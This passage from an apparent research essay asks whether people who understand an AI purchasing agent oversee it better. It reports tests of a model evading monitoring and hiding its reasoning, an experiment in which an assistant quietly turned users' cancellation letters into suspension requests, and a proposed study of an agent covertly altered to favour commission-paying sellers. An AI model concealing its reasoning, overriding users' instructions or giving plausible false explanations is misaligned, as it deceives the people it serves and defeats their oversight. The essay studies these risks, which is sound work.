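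The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra concealed its reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, and found it less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The overview therefore doesn't show that agents routinely hide their reasons from the people they work for. Still, innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence of innocent conduct with Astra than it was with the earlier model. The same caution applies to the kind of agent Kim and colleagues propose, which teaches its user about itself.

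### When people only think they understand

An officer who realizes she doesn't know why the agent dropped the foundry can ask an engineer, call the foundry, limit what the agent may do, or decide that its tested record is good enough. If she wrongly believes she knows why, she has no reason to do any of these things. Similarly, the man in Gerald Dworkin's example never uses the unlocked door of his cell because he believes every door is locked, though he might have tried the handles if he had been unsure.

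Suppose the agent proposes to drop 20 suppliers and has misread an email in four cases. If the officer knows that she can't tell which proposals are sound, she might phone five of the suppliers at random, which would give her a 72% chance of finding at least one mistake. If she found one, she could phone the rest. But if she reads a plausible reason beside each name, such as "slow to respond", she may not phone any of them.

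She may also pass the false reason on. If she tells the foundry's owner that he lost the account because he was slow to respond, he might hire someone to answer the phone. It would have been better for him if she had said she didn't know. She might also come to think of small foundries as unresponsive and buy accordingly. On the end view, the false account leaves her no better off than knowing nothing, because it gives her no understanding, and she doesn't know that she lacks it.

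An experiment in *When History Overrides Intent* offers a rough parallel. It had 360 participants, and the instruction was to cancel something by letter. When the AI assistant openly resisted, fewer people finished the task, but the letters they sent did carry out the instruction. When the assistant produced a letter that only asked for a suspension, 75.0% sent it, including 11 people whose final stated intention was still to cancel. Some of the others may have been persuaded that suspension was better, and even the 11 may have noticed the change and let it pass. But open resistance at least made the disagreement obvious. If an agent sent the letters itself, people would lose their last chance to read them beforehand.

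A false belief about an agent isn't always worse than ignorance. Many people misunderstand how their brakes work but still stop safely. Zhu and colleagues accept simplifications that preserve the relationships that matter for the intended use. Doubt can also do harm, since a purchasing officer who suspects every order may overrule good ones. A false sense of understanding is most dangerous when it keeps her from checking something she otherwise would have, such as the agent's goal or the reason it gives for dropping a supplier.

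### An experiment nobody has run

Neither these studies nor the experiments on explanations and reliance tested whether people who understand an agent better also govern their work better.

One way to find out would be to have 640 purchasing officers work with the same agent in a realistic simulation for several weeks. Researchers would assign them at random to four groups of 160:

- The first group would see only the agent's ordinary summaries.
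- The second would also see its error rate and an independent audit.
- The third would see all of this and learn the agent's goal and rules, until its members could predict what the agent would do in new cases.
- The fourth would see the summaries with plausible but false explanations.

Every group would train for the same length of time, and those not learning about the agent would take unrelated lessons. Before starting, the officers would write down their priorities, including what they would pay to keep an old supplier. Halfway through, the researchers would alter the agent so that it favoured sellers who paid a commission, then count how many officers noticed and changed its instructions. They would also check whether the orders matched each officer's priorities, including any she had revised after reflection, and whether she could correctly explain to a supplier why he had lost an order.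 With 160 people in each group, the researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 45% in the share who noticed the commission.

If the officers who could predict the agent did better than those who had only the error rate and the audit, that would directly support premise 2 on the means view. If the two groups did equally well, a good record and a good auditor would probably be enough for this kind of work. If the officers with false explanations did worse than those with bare summaries, that would be evidence that misunderstanding an agent is worse than not understanding it.

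No result could refute the view that understanding an agent is valuable as an end in itself. On this view, an officer who doesn't understand her agent loses something even when her orders fit her priorities and her answers to suppliers are true. Researchers could ask officers whether they would give up understanding an agent that never made mistakes. The answers would show what the officers value, but philosophers would still disagree about whether the officers were right to value it.
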